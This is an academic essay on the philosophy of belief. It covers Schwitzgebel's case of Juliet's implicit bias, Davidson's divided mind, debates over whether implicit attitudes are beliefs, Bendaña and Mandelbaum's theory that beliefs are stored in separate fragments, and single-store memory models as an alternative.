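The opposite view is that Juliet believes what she acts on. David Hunter holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would further one's goals if it were true. He allows for "alienated" beliefs, which the believer judges to be false or unjustified, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and disown the desire. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, also gives action priority over speech. He argues that we have to choose between them, because connections with speech and with action can't both be part of what belief is if people can say one thing and do another.

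Marley-Payne thinks intellectualism appeals partly because people see beliefs as intelligent states and assume that only conscious, verbal thinking is sophisticated enough to count as intelligent. Schwitzgebel's examples are evidence against this view. Logic teachers spot a fallacy in a student's homework at a glance, and witty people are often surprised by their own replies.

*Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* draws a similar conclusion from Peter Carruthers's theory of consciousness. Carruthers argues that only sensory states are conscious, and that what we call conscious thoughts are images in working memory, usually of sentences. If he is right, all belief is unconscious. A biased person then has the biased belief and no conscious belief that could override it.

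On this account, Juliet can be wrong about what she believes. She can't learn what she believes by reflection, but she might learn it from a list of the grades she has given, so a colleague who shows her that her grading doesn't match what she says is telling her something new about her beliefs. New evidence changes her mind only if it changes how she reacts.

Her sincere opinion also guides what she does, which is a problem for Hunter's account. Openly racist remarks shock her, and she sometimes makes an effort to read black students' comments generously. These actions make sense if the groups are equal, so by Hunter's own definition they are signs of the belief she is supposed to lack. Hunter's best reply is that they are exceptions. Schwitzgebel finds this reply plausible to a degree, since reflective moments are rare, and says he would attribute the racist belief if he had to choose,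 but he doesn't think we have to. Someone who rejects a belief as false has already stopped acting on it in at least one important respect, so on Schwitzgebel's view an alienated belief is never a complete one.

### In between

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the groups are equally intelligent. On his dispositional account, she has some of the dispositions typical of that belief and lacks others. He compares her to his computer, which is stable unless it has recently run a print job. "It's stable" is a good enough answer if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Someone who wants to describe the computer carefully should just say when it crashes, without calling it stable or unstable.

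We can say that Juliet believes in equality if we only want to know which side she will take in a debate, and we can tell a black student choosing a class that she doesn't, but both descriptions need qualification. Schwitzgebel thinks rival theories of belief should also allow for such cases, because a representation can play some of the roles typical of a belief and not others.

When Juliet reflects, she shows one important disposition out of many. When someone points out the mismatch, she should conclude that she doesn't fully believe what she has been saying. Evidence may change some of her dispositions long before others. Often a person's dispositions all change at once, as when Schwitzgebel hears that the department has a new chair and immediately knows whose office to visit and whose mailbox to use. Even then, he may find himself walking towards the old chair's office the next day.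 He thinks attitudes that reflect our values change much more slowly, and with effort.

One difficulty is that being in between believing and not believing doesn't sound like a fault. A man who is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends has an uneven character but hasn't made a mistake, whereas Juliet seems to have gone wrong by her own standards. A defender can answer that beliefs are valuable because they let what we learn guide what we do. Juliet's reading about intelligence ought to affect how she grades, and it doesn't. This explains why her condition is bad for her and her students, but it is less clear that this explains why the condition is irrational, unless irrationality is just a failure of this kind.

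The view may also fail to explain Juliet's behaviour, even if it describes it accurately. Schwitzgebel defends it partly on practical grounds. He argues that if philosophers say she believes in equality, people like her can feel comfortable once they have the right opinions, and he wants the word "belief" to draw attention to how they live. That is a reason to use the word his way, but it doesn't explain what is going on in Juliet's head.

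### Two beliefs for different situations

A fragmentation theorist would say that Juliet has both beliefs and uses them in different situations. In Darrell Rowbottom's version, her degree of belief changes with the context, so she is confident of equality when debating it and much less confident when she looks over a new class.

Schwitzgebel argues against the view that Juliet, who sincerely says the races are equally intelligent but often acts otherwise, switches between two beliefs. Beliefs don't lapse when we turn to something else, so she ought to have some general attitude about race even while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about it. She might also grade a black student's essay on intellectual equality and undervalue it while agreeing with its conclusion. Since she does both at once, she can't be switching from one belief to the other.

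These are good objections to the view that Juliet's belief comes and goes, but weaker objections to the view that she has both beliefs all along, which Schwitzgebel tentatively attributes to Brie Gertler. On this view, Juliet has both beliefs while she mows the lawn but uses neither. When she grades the essay, she uses one to assess its thesis and the other to assess its author. An access table would give these tasks separate rows, as it did for Ron's chess moves and his advice.

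Schwitzgebel finds it confusing to say flatly that Juliet believes both things, and compares it to calling his computer both reliable and unreliable. Once we have said in which respects she acts as an egalitarian and in which she doesn't, he sees nothing useful to add. He concedes that a mind might contain contradictory representations in different subsystems. But he points out that we don't believe every representation in our heads, such as those in early vision, and he thinks belief requires wider integration. Bendaña and Mandelbaum let readers who reserve "belief" for reflectively endorsed states substitute "information", which doesn't change their question about storage.

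The view's fairly distinctive prediction is that each belief should respond to evidence that arrives while it is in use. A seminar on intelligence might therefore not change Juliet's grading, while a reminder as she picks up an essay might help. The view also predicts that if both beliefs were in use together, one should give way, as happened to Lewis. This is harder to reconcile with Juliet's case. Someone could say that her reflections involve only the egalitarian belief, even when they are about the other one, much as a person can know that they have a phobia without feeling afraid. This could be true, but we would need some way to tell when a belief is in use other than whether it changed.

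### Davidson's divided mind

People sometimes say that part of Juliet believes one thing and part of her believes another. Schwitzgebel is wary of taking this literally, because he doesn't know how the parts would communicate or how much they would duplicate each other. Donald Davidson developed the idea more carefully in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982).

Davidson thought that irrationality involves a mental state that causes another without being a reason for it. This can easily happen between two people. If I want you to come into my garden, I can grow a beautiful flower there, and you may come in to look at it. My wish caused your action but wasn't your reason for it. Davidson argued that when something similar happens within one person, we should think of the mind as having quasi-independent parts, with beliefs and desires that support one another as reasons within each part but can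 act as mere causes between parts.

Suppose Juliet has an unacknowledged wish to think well of people like herself, and this wish makes a white student's essay seem cleverer. The wish explains her judgement but doesn't justify it. On Davidson's account, it belongs to a different part of her mind from the standards she thinks she is grading by.

Davidson held that a person's beliefs are whatever makes the best sense of them as a largely rational person. In *Deception and Division* (1985), he allowed, as Lewis had, that a person can believe two conflicting things without believing them together. He therefore placed a boundary between any obviously conflicting beliefs. Reflection should give Juliet the egalitarian answer, since she reasons from the beliefs on one side of the boundary. New evidence can persuade her only where it connects with her other beliefs. If someone shows her the mismatch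 and she considers both beliefs together, she can't keep both. Like the fragmentation theorist, Davidson has to say that she often fails to consider them together, even when she admits to being biased.

The usual objection to dividing the mind is that the parts look like little people, each with beliefs and aims, so we explain one puzzling person by adding several more. Davidson replied that a part need not contain a little agent, and that the parts can overlap and share most of their contents. He also said that introspection doesn't reveal the boundaries between them, which are aids to describing irrationality coherently. That answers the objection, but it means his divisions tell us very little about how the mind stores information.

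### Are implicit attitudes associations or beliefs?

Psychologists call whatever causes reactions like Juliet's an implicit attitude. A common measure is the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. Schwitzgebel expects that Juliet would do worse when dark-skinned faces shared a key with positive words than when light-skinned faces did.

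On the associative view, thinking of one thing brings another to mind. An association between salt and pepper isn't true or false, and nothing follows from it. If Juliet's attitude is like that, she has no second belief to contradict the first. Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, proposes testing whether an attitude is sensitive to logical words such as "not" and "if". Beliefs are, and implicit attitudes seem not to be, although he says that gaps in the research leave the matter inconclusive.

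An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, which Gendler describes in detail, illustrates this insensitivity. People watched an experimenter pour sugar from a shop packet into two bottles, then labelled the bottles themselves, one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Many were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid containing sugar from the second bottle. The effect was somewhat weaker than in an earlier experiment where the label said the bottle contained cyanide, so the word "not" may have made some difference, but far less than it should have.

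Eric Mandelbaum's *Against Alief* uses Rozin's experiment to argue the opposite. We would expect an association to have general effects. People who hold a warm cup of coffee, for example, become friendlier in general, not just towards the cup. But Rozin's participants avoided one particular drink. If they had merely thought of cyanide, then of danger, then of avoidance, they would have had no more reason to avoid the drink than the window or the experimenter. Mandelbaum concludes that they must have had a thought with the structure "that is dangerous cyanide". Juliet's reactions are similarly specific, since she doubts a particular student or applicant.

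His other argument concerns inference. Fans will pay a lot for a bandana that George Clooney has worn, but much less if someone has washed it since. Mandelbaum thinks that they unconsciously take the cloth to contain something of Clooney and infer that washing removes it. He argues that if Gendler's aliefs have the structure of a complete thought, they look like ordinary beliefs, and if they are bare associations, they can't explain the behaviour. The bandana argument seems to me the weaker of his two, because a fan could consciously prefer an unwashed souvenir. Mandelbaum's *Attitude, Inference, Association* is closer to Juliet's case, since it argues from experiments in which reasoning changes implicit attitudes.

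*Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* agrees that implicit attitudes are more than associations, but denies that they are beliefs because they take part in too few inferences. We expect people to use what they believe in all sorts of reasoning, but implicit attitudes play a part in only some of it.

Joseph Bendaña's *Implicit Attitudes Are (Probably) Beliefs* argues that we should expect beliefs in a fragmented mind to be patchy. He first presents a dilemma for the criteria that are supposed to separate implicit attitudes from beliefs. Responsiveness to evidence can illustrate such a dilemma. If beliefs have to change readily when the evidence does, many of Juliet's political convictions aren't beliefs, but if they only have to be capable of changing, her reactions to students may well qualify. Bendaña then uses fragmentation to explain the puzzling results. The minimal form of the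 idea, in Bendaña (2024), *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, is that people have selective access to their information, which depends on other factors. An attitude could then stay the same after an argument because the argument never reached it.

Fragmentation explains well why Juliet's reading doesn't affect her grading, but it explains the bottles less well. The participants read "not" and "poison" on the same label at the same moment, so whatever produced their reluctance had access to "poison" but was apparently little affected by "not". A defender has to add that some beliefs form or operate in a way that handles negation badly, and that addition explains the result, rather than the fragmentation.

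Scores on implicit measures are also hard to interpret. What comes to mind during a test varies with the context and reflects common stereotypes as well as personal experience. The tests supply words such as "good" and "bad", so anything favourable or unfavourable that someone knows about a group can affect how fast they respond. A score may therefore mix beliefs, feelings and evaluations of different aspects of a group, and it isn't a direct measure of one settled attitude. Juliet's score is weak evidence that she believes anything about intelligence in particular. Changes in scores between contexts are also weak evidence for separate stores, because context could affect what someone recalls from a single store. The same applies when bias returns after training.

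Perhaps no single kind of mental state explains why people act against what they sincerely say. *What is an Attitude?* sets out the proposal that an attitude is a trait, like honesty, which depends on many associations, beliefs, emotions and powers of self-control. Cermeño-Aínsa (2023), in *The Underlying Mechanisms of Implicit Bias*, reviews models based on association, belief and mental imagery and suggests that they can be reconciled. Mandelbaum assumes for the sake of argument that one structure is involved in most implicit bias, but admits that the assumption is probably false.

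### What each account needs

The accounts give different answers to the earlier questions about attribution and storage.

| Account of Juliet | Indexed attributions of belief? | Separate stores? |
|---|---|---|
| She believes what she says | No | No |
| She believes what she acts on | No | No |
| She has a belief and a conflicting alief | No | No, but she needs a second kind of mental state |
| She is in between | No, though her dispositions vary with the situation | No |
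| Her belief shifts with the context | Yes | No |
| She has two contradictory beliefs | Yes, to predict which one she will use | Only on some versions |
| Her mind has Davidson's parts | Yes, relative to a part | No |

Schwitzgebel allows different answers to "does Juliet believe it?", depending on what the person asking wants to know, whereas indexed attributions vary with Juliet's situation. His full description of her doesn't index belief at all, because at that level of detail he stops using the word "belief".

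Contradictory beliefs require separate stores only if independent storage is what keeps them from interacting. Bendaña's minimal version of fragmentation doesn't require separate stores, since a single store with selective access would satisfy it. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* argues that when stored beliefs help explain implicit bias, the explanation rests on access to those beliefs, and fragmentation adds nothing to it. Showing that Juliet has two stores would require evidence that mental processes can access and revise one of her beliefs without affecting the other, and that limited recall from a single store can't explain the difference.

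## The theory that beliefs are kept in separate stores

Bendaña and Mandelbaum offer an unusually specific theory of how a mind could store its beliefs separately, in what they call fragments. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) had already argued, in *Against dispositionalism*, that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that general facts about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what those relations are. The theory of fragments describes how people might store them.

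Philosophers often picture this storage as a "belief box". Critics object that the picture makes belief all-or-nothing, or turns beliefs into things. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reply that talk of a box only means that beliefs are states with a certain role in the mind, and implies nothing about how the box is organised. They argue against the web model, which does make a claim about organisation. The web model is attractive because any belief can turn out to bear on any other. For example, your beliefs about pop music bear on your beliefs about dinosaurs if you got both from someone you now think is a liar.

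### The web model and its rival

Bendaña and Mandelbaum break the web model down into five theses and set five of their own against them.

| Subject | Web model | Architectural fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | *Unity*: one store holds all of a person's beliefs | *Isolation*: several stores hold them, and mental processes can access each one independently |
| Scope of revision | *Quineanism*: revision is sensitive to the whole set of beliefs | *Locality*: revision normally takes place in one fragment at a time |
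| Contradictions | *Consistency*: when one belief changes, all the others adjust to stay consistent with it | *Inconsistency*: a contradiction within a fragment sets off a revision, but a contradiction between fragments need not |
| Duplicates | *Uniqueness*: the store contains no duplicates | *Redundancy*: different fragments may contain copies of the same belief |
| Resistance to change | *Conservatism*: the more revisions a change would require, the less likely it is | *Multiple Resistance*: the beliefs with the most copies resist revision most |

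It isn't clear that anyone has held all five web theses. Cherniak read Quine as describing how people's beliefs actually change, but noted that Quine could also be read as describing how a rational person's beliefs ought to change. On that second reading, ordinary lapses would be no evidence against Quine. Bendaña and Mandelbaum are not very concerned with who endorsed the theses. They think the theses are implicit in many models of the mind, including well-known computer models in which any information in memory is available for the task at hand.

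The two sets of theses lead to opposite predictions about contradictions. On the web model, new information should remove whatever contradicts it. People may still make mistakes, but a contradiction that survives is a malfunction. On the rival model, people should accumulate contradictions, because new information goes into one fragment and nothing automatically compares it with the rest. Suppose a friend tells you a lot about velociraptors at a museum, and you later discover at a party that this friend makes things up. If the web model is right, your beliefs about velociraptors should weaken immediately. If beliefs are in fragments, you may revise only the fragment you are using at the party, and go on repeating the museum stories for years.

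The two views also make different predictions about context. If all of a person's beliefs guide their reasoning, changing something irrelevant to the task, such as the room, shouldn't typically affect what they recall. Isolation and Locality imply that it often will, and that a person can give independent answers to the same question in different settings.

The last disagreement is about which beliefs are hardest to change. Giving up a belief about logic or arithmetic could require infinitely many other changes, so according to Conservatism, these beliefs should be the most secure. Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict that beliefs people identify with will be more secure. Their prediction doesn't follow from Multiple Resistance alone, because it also assumes that those beliefs have the most copies.

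One could reject the web model without accepting every part of its rival. For instance, a mind might have several stores but no duplicates. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't claim to have shown that either model is true, and suspect that the truth lies somewhere between them.

The thesis of Inconsistency is also narrow, since it applies only when a fragment contains both a belief and its negation. Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton don't include such a pair, and any two of them could be true together. Even if all three were in one fragment, the thesis wouldn't apply until he inferred from two of them that the third was false.

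### Following one fact through the system

The ten theses don't explain how fragments form or how the mind finds anything in them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose several principles to explain both, but they call these principles speculative and present them as one hypothesis that the evidence doesn't obviously rule out.

Their main example is an imaginary New York café called Bar Bert. Suppose a woman called Nora goes there for the first time. Under the Environmental Principle, a new environment opens a new fragment. The fragment's heading is Nora's concept of the café, and what she learns there goes into the fragment. If she learns the word "pusillanimous" in the café, she should later recall its meaning faster after a reminder of Bar Bert. Recalling the word should also bring back other things she learned there.

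Fragments for particular places tend to contain more information than fragments for the regions around them. A traveller visiting Spain for the first time opens a fragment for Spain, but she also opens one for Madrid airport and another for the Sagrada Familia, and she stores much of what she learns in those.

Nora becomes a regular at Bar Bert, where she hears that warblers migrate through New York in May. A familiar place reactivates its existing fragment, so she stores this fact under the heading "Bar Bert". If she is busy or distracted, it stays there. If she wants to see more warblers, she may copy it into a new fragment with the heading "warbler", since any concept can become a heading if it matters enough to the person.

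Some weeks later, Nora is looking at birds in a park and wonders when the warblers come through. By the Headings Principle, a cue starts a search through the headings of fragments, not their contents. The search goes roughly as follows:

1. It starts with the fragment that is already active, which normally depends on where she is. Here it is the one for the park.
2. It looks for a fragment with the heading "warbler".
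3. If there isn't one, it tries something else that she has noticed or is thinking about, such as "tree" or "New York". This is the Secondary Property Principle.
4. If no heading fits, it tries a fragment that was active very recently. This is the Recency Principle.
5. If that fails too, it tries the largest fragment, meaning the one with the most links between different beliefs. This is the Size Principle.

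In their own example of a similar search, Bendaña and Mandelbaum give recency a smaller role, using it to choose between fragments that share a secondary heading. They also use these principles to explain where people store new information. If Nora sees a warbler in a familiar place and has no "warbler" fragment, she may store what she learns under "tree".

If Nora copied the fact about warblers, the search ends at the second step. If she didn't, the only copy is under "Bar Bert", and nothing in the park matches that heading. She then won't be able to answer, even though she has the information, unless that fragment is her largest or was active very recently. If a friend suggests coffee at Bar Bert, the name matches the heading, and she might remember that the answer is May. An access table would include May in one row and omit it from the other, and the principles are meant to explain this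 difference.

The theory seems too strict as it stands. Most of us can't say where we learned most of what we know, but we recall a lot of it far from that place. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can reply that people copy useful facts into other fragments, and Redundancy sets no limit on the number of copies. But then whether Nora remembers depends mainly on the copying, and they give few details about it beyond the roles of importance and distraction.

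Searching by headings could also, more strangely, make people miss information because of where they heard it. If a friend at another café, Cafe Cat, tells Nora about Bar Bert, she stores this information under "Cafe Cat". A later mention of Bar Bert opens the "Bar Bert" fragment, even if the "Cafe Cat" fragment contains more about Bar Bert. Nora could therefore hear at Cafe Cat that Bar Bert has closed and still turn up there for breakfast. People do make mistakes like this, but the theory needs to explain why they don't make them more often.

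### When contradictory beliefs become active together

Suppose a birdwatcher in the park tells Nora that the warblers come through in April and are gone by May. She believes this too, and it goes into the fragment for the park. She now has contradictory beliefs about warblers but feels no discomfort, because the two fragments aren't active at the same time.

In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, a fragment stays inactive unless a search looks for its heading, and the search stops once it finds that heading. Contradictory beliefs in different fragments are therefore unlikely to become active together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think this is largely how people manage to act sensibly despite their contradictions. They borrow the principle of letting sleeping dogs lie from the computer scientist Drew McDermott.

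Back at Bar Bert, someone may still ask Nora about the birdwatcher she met in the park, which would activate both fragments. By the principle called Merge, the two fragments then combine into a single consistent one, which keeps only the stronger belief about warblers. Her mind may delete the weaker belief, deactivate it or move it to another fragment, where it has fewer connections and is less likely to come to mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum doubt that people ever erase a belief just because they no longer have evidence for it, so if the April belief is the stronger one, the May belief probably remains somewhere in her mind.

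A contradiction within one fragment always triggers a revision because it causes cognitive dissonance, a discomfort that people try to relieve. Nora could distract herself or have a drink, but the discomfort would return until she revised one of the beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that she will revise the belief with less evidence or, more likely, the one she identifies with less.

They also describe an alternative to Merge, in which two fragments come to agree but remain separate. The two could then diverge again as new information reached only one of them. After a merger, Lewis would have a single map of Princeton, but if his fragments only agreed, he might gradually become confused again.

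Merge is the principle they most explicitly call speculative. Their evidence is that people whose attitudes have changed find it hard to recover their earlier attitude and tend to think they always held the new one. This fits Merge, but it also fits the web model, in which the new belief replaces the old. Better evidence would be that the right reminder sometimes brings the losing belief back, as it should if people usually move that belief elsewhere.

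Merge also doesn't easily explain contradictions that people notice but can't get rid of. Juliet's biased grading, for instance, could continue after she noticed it. Aronowitz's example is Augustine, who wrote in his *Confessions* that he came to think God was immaterial but kept picturing God as spread out in space. The images returned as soon as he drove them away. Aronowitz suggests that this conflict might have lasted because one side of it was visual and the other abstract. If so, the important division was between two ways of thinking, and it isn't clear that separate stores add anything to the explanation.

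Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, replies to Lisa Bortolotti, who argues that compartments can't explain why people sometimes recognise an inconsistency and refuse to correct it. In her main example, people choose differently between the same two options depending on the wording, and stand by both choices after the experimenters explain the inconsistency. Lengbeyer suggests that these people may be switching quickly between beliefs, without noticing, as their purposes change. Bendaña and Mandelbaum similarly allow that fragments might become active and inactive within a second.

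This could be right, but it makes Merge very hard to test without some independent sign of which beliefs are active.

### Why beliefs about oneself resist revision

Bendaña and Mandelbaum suppose that most people have core beliefs about themselves, for example that they are good, smart and reliable. People needn't be conscious of these beliefs. Some people, many of them depressed, believe instead that they are bad.

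They compare two pieces of news to show how strong core beliefs are. If you heard that mathematicians had invented algebras in which 2 + 2 isn't always 4, you might be surprised and curious. If you heard that ethicists had been watching you and had concluded that you were a very bad person, you would probably react much more strongly. You might accept the first claim on the experts' word, but perhaps no evidence would convince you of the second.

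This comparison is less useful than it looks, because someone can accept that such an algebra exists without giving up any belief about ordinary addition. On a clock with three hours, two hours after two o'clock is one o'clock, and learning this doesn't make anyone doubt that 2 + 2 = 4. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also say that people would accept from logicians that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q", is invalid. Rejecting that rule would be a real revision, but most people have never formulated it, and they would presumably go on reasoning in accordance with it whatever the logicians told them.

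The better argument for separate stores comes from cognitive dissonance. Early researchers thought that logically inconsistent attitudes caused dissonance, but this didn't seem to fit some standard cases. A smoker who knows that smoking is harmful may feel dissonance, although "I smoke" and "smoking is bad for me" can both be true. But if dissonance doesn't require a contradiction, it is hard to predict when it will occur, and psychologists could use it to explain any change of attitude.

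Bendaña and Mandelbaum restore the contradiction by adding a core belief. They consider someone who joins the Marines after a long and painful initiation and likes them more because of it. She unconsciously reasons that she put a lot of effort into joining, that only an idiot would do that without liking the Marines, and that she is not an idiot. These three beliefs imply that she likes the Marines, so they would contradict her attitude if she didn't. The smoker's case could work the same way, with the premise that only an idiot would knowingly do something so harmful.

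If this account is right, the effect should disappear when we remove one of the premises. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, this happens with people who have low self-esteem. They are more ready to think that they are stupid, and they don't show the usual increase in liking after a hard initiation.

The same beliefs about oneself seem to be involved in choosing an appliance, a restaurant or a spouse. In a fragmented mind, a belief can affect all of these decisions if each fragment contains a copy of it. The theory connects dissonance to Multiple Resistance by proposing that core beliefs have many copies, which make them both always available and hard to change. For example, suppose each attempt to change someone's mind reaches one unchanged copy of a belief and changes it half the time. Changing the belief completely would then take two attempts on average if it had one copy, and twenty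 if it had ten.

But this doesn't explain why a person rejects the evidence in the first place, only why a belief comes back in other settings. Someone who has just heard the ethicists' verdict is in only one setting, and perhaps has only one copy of "I am a good person" active. Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that a belief with many copies will be connected to more contents and take part in more inferences. If those connections make the belief so hard to give up, the explanation begins to resemble the conservatism of the web model.

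They also allow that core beliefs might be built into the mind's architecture instead of being copied into every fragment. The beliefs would still be available everywhere, but copying would no longer explain why. So the evidence about dissonance supports the claim that beliefs about oneself are widely available more strongly than the claim that people store many copies of them.

The account has another tension. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that someone with a core belief may also have the opposite belief, but also that the most central beliefs would be in every fragment. If every fragment contains "I am a good person", and contradictions within a fragment trigger revision, then "I am a bad person" cannot last in any fragment. They can avoid this by saying that core beliefs are in most fragments, not all. That seems sensible anyway, since they accept that some people think of themselves very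 differently in different areas of life.

### Grouping by place, subject or task

Bendaña and Mandelbaum see their theory as an extension of Cherniak's, which they thought lacked detail. The main difference is that Cherniak's compartments group beliefs by subject, whereas Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fragments mostly contain what someone learned in the same place. Things learned in a café can therefore share a fragment even if they are about different subjects.

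Cherniak's argument supports only some ways of dividing memory. If compartments are too large, searching one takes too long, and if they are too small, the search is likely to pick the wrong one. A mind with very many small, sharply defined compartments would break up into unrelated pieces, and a mind with a few large ones might look more like several people. Even with a reasonable number of compartments, a mind could fail because it groups the wrong beliefs together. A system that filed Nora's knowledge of birds with her knowledge of coffee would have this last problem, unless copying the important facts under better headings largely made up for it.

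Cherniak's compartments are also less strict than Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fragments. Someone is more likely to notice a contradiction between two beliefs in the same compartment, but may still miss it. In his example, Jones proves at different stages of a long derivation that *a* = *b* and that *b* = *c*, and then wonders whether *a* = *c*. Jones hasn't forgotten either result, but isn't thinking about both at the same time. Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that people detect contradictions within a fragment automatically. Unless fragments are tiny, people would have to keep track of far more than the half-dozen items that Cherniak thought short-term memory could hold.

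In Lengbeyer's version, the mind stores information in clusters that match recognisable kinds of activity. This seems to me to fit Cherniak's argument better than grouping by place, since the information we used the last time we did something is often what we need when we do it again.

Lengbeyer also uses the theory to answer Simon Evnine, who asks how a person can believe something that doesn't guide their reasoning when it is relevant. Lengbeyer says a belief can be relevant to the topic without being relevant to the task. A scientist who worships the sun may use one set of beliefs in prayer and another at the telescope. Lengbeyer adds that a simplified idea is sometimes more useful than the accurate one, so keeping the two apart can help. But people seem to merely accept some of these ideas, treating them as true for a limited purpose without believing them. A builder who treats the ground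 as flat when planning a garage still believes that the Earth is round, and doesn't seem to need a second belief about its shape.

### Fragments and mental files

Philosophers who work on how we think about particular things use a similar idea, the mental file. A file is a bundle of information that a person treats as being about one object. In Aronowitz's example, someone thinks of Havel the politician and Havel the playwright without realising they are the same man. She has two files for him, and if she finds out, she can merge them.

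Two beliefs can be in the same fragment but different files, or in the same file but different fragments. Suppose this person believes that the politician lived in a castle and that the playwright never did. Both beliefs could be in the same fragment and come to mind during the same conversation. They can't both be true, but she has no reason to revise either, because as far as she knows they are about different men. Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat contradiction mainly as a matter of the form of the representations, so this kind of mistake is possible even on the web model and is therefore not evidence for fragments.

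Information about one object can also be spread across several fragments. Nora learned some things about Bar Bert while she was there and others at Cafe Cat. A file on Bar Bert would contain everything she takes to be about it, while her fragments divide the same information by where she learned it. In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, the philosopher Michael Murez argues that files and fragments play different, complementary roles, and defends a model of belief that includes both, although he thinks they face the same dilemma about how much they explain. Nora might have a Bar Bert file in each of the two fragments. She would then have a problem of access if she remembered only one file, and would be mistaken about identity if she didn't realise that both were about the same café.

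In practice, the difference between fragments and files is less sharp. Bendaña and Mandelbaum compare searching fragments to searching files, and a fragment with the heading "warbler" looks a lot like a file on warblers.

A similar question arises about whether the mind really contains mental files. Goodman and Gray argue that we don't need mental files to explain why someone treats several thoughts as being about the same thing. Clarke replies in *Mental Filing Systems* that their revision of the theory is misguided.

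### A weaker version of the theory

In a 2024 dissertation at the City University of New York, Bendaña works with the minimal definition of fragmentation, which requires only selective access to information. This is much weaker than the five theses. We should still expect recall to vary with the situation, and contradictions can still go unnoticed. But the definition doesn't imply that people have duplicate beliefs, or that beliefs about oneself will be the hardest to change. It also doesn't require separate stores, though Bendaña and Mandelbaum had already said they saw no important difference between two stores and a single store that a person can only partly access.

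Bendaña argues that even this version isn't neutral about what belief is. Critics of representationalism say that it credits people with too few beliefs. He thinks selective access undercuts some classic versions of this argument and also makes a naive dispositionalism less explanatory. For example, if believing that warblers come in May were just being disposed to act and answer accordingly, Nora would seem to lack the belief while in the park and have it again when someone mentioned the café. A more careful dispositionalist can describe both dispositions, as Elga and Rayo do with their tables, but would still have to explain why the café makes the difference.

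The dissertation also asks what fragmentation means for rationality. If the rules of rationality apply only within fragments, contradictions between a person's fragments can't be irrational. Bendaña thinks there are compelling examples of rules that apply across fragments, but argues that accepting them means giving up the idea that the rules are impersonal. Cherniak could call Smith's mistake with the match irrational and still defend the kind of memory that led to it. But if the rules applied only within fragments, and Smith's beliefs about flames and about light were in different fragments, we couldn't call the mistake irrational.

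## Do experiments on memory and reasoning show separate stores?

If the mind keeps beliefs in separate stores, people should be able to hold contradictory beliefs for a long time, and changing the room or rewording a question should affect what they recall. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite many experiments in which something like this seems to happen, and argue that the web model can't explain them. I think they are mostly right about the web model, which makes all of a person's information available for every task. But people could also keep everything in one store and use cues to retrieve it. Recall would still depend on the situation, because different situations provide different cues.

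### How one store can give different answers

Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal_". Norby uses this example in *Against fragmentation* to show that cues affect what people retrieve, which psychologists call cue-dependent retrieval. According to one common principle, a cue works better the more it overlaps with what the person stored. Norby adds that two memories in the same memory system can respond to different cues.

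In a simple model, each item in memory has a score for how well it matches the current cue, and the chance that it comes to mind is its score divided by the total for all items. Suppose you read that a burning warehouse contained gas cylinders, and later read that this was a mistake. If someone asks why the fire was so intense, the scores might be 6 for the cylinders, 1 for the correction and 3 for everything else. You then think of the cylinders 60% of the time and the correction 10% of the time. If someone asks whether the report contained any corrections, the scores might be 1 for the cylinders, 8 for the correction and 1 for everything else, so you think of the correction 80% of the time. You would seem to believe the correction when asked about it and ignore it when explaining the fire, even though everything is in one store.

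Retrieved-context models also offer an explanation of where many cues come from. In the temporal context model, which Marc Howard and Michael Kahana published in 2002, the mind maintains a gradually changing blend of recent experience, called a context. Each new experience becomes linked to the context at the time. Recalling the experience later brings back part of that context, which helps the person recall other things from the same time. People therefore tend to recall things together if they learned them together, even if those things aren't kept in a separate store. On this model, recall should get gradually worse as the current context becomes less like the old one, whereas switching from one separate store to another should cause a sharper drop.

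### Conditioned responses that return

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's first evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in room A that food follows a bell, and starts to salivate when the bell rings. In room B, experimenters ring the bell repeatedly without giving food, until the dog stops salivating. When they take the dog back to room A, it salivates at the bell again. Psychologists call this renewal. It also occurs in humans and in almost every kind of conditioning researchers have tested for it, even after as many as 160 trials without the reward or punishment. The response can also return after time passes, without any change of room.

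On the separate-store explanation, room A reactivates the fragment that the dog formed there. That fragment was inactive in room B, so hearing the bell without food there left it unchanged. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say it is unclear how the web model could accommodate this. But food follows the bell in room A and not in room B, so the dog can expect both without contradiction, and a fully unified mind could hold both expectations.

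Samuel Gershman and colleagues have developed models in which an animal learns this by working out which situation it is in. These are called latent-cause models, because the animal can't observe the situation directly and has to infer it from what happens. On each trial, the animal compares two possibilities:

- It is in a situation it has met before. This is more likely the more often it has met that situation, and the better the current events fit what happened then.
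- It is in a new situation. This always has some chance of being true, and gains support when nothing familiar fits.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the dog has heard the bell 20 times in room A, always followed by food. Before considering the evidence of a new trial, it gives the old situation a probability of 20/21 and a new one 1/21. In the old situation, it expects both room A and food with a probability of 21/22 each. In a new situation, it treats either room as equally likely, and food as likely as no food. Now the bell rings in room B and no food comes:

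- Old situation: 20/21 × 1/22 × 1/22 ≈ 0.002
- New situation: 1/21 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.012

A new situation is about six times as likely as the old one, so the dog mostly learns about the new situation and leaves its expectations about the old one almost unchanged. When the dog returns to room A, the room is strong evidence for the old situation, so the dog expects food. If the food had first failed to arrive in room A, the old situation would have remained more than three times as likely as a new one, and the dog would have revised its expectations about the old situation instead.

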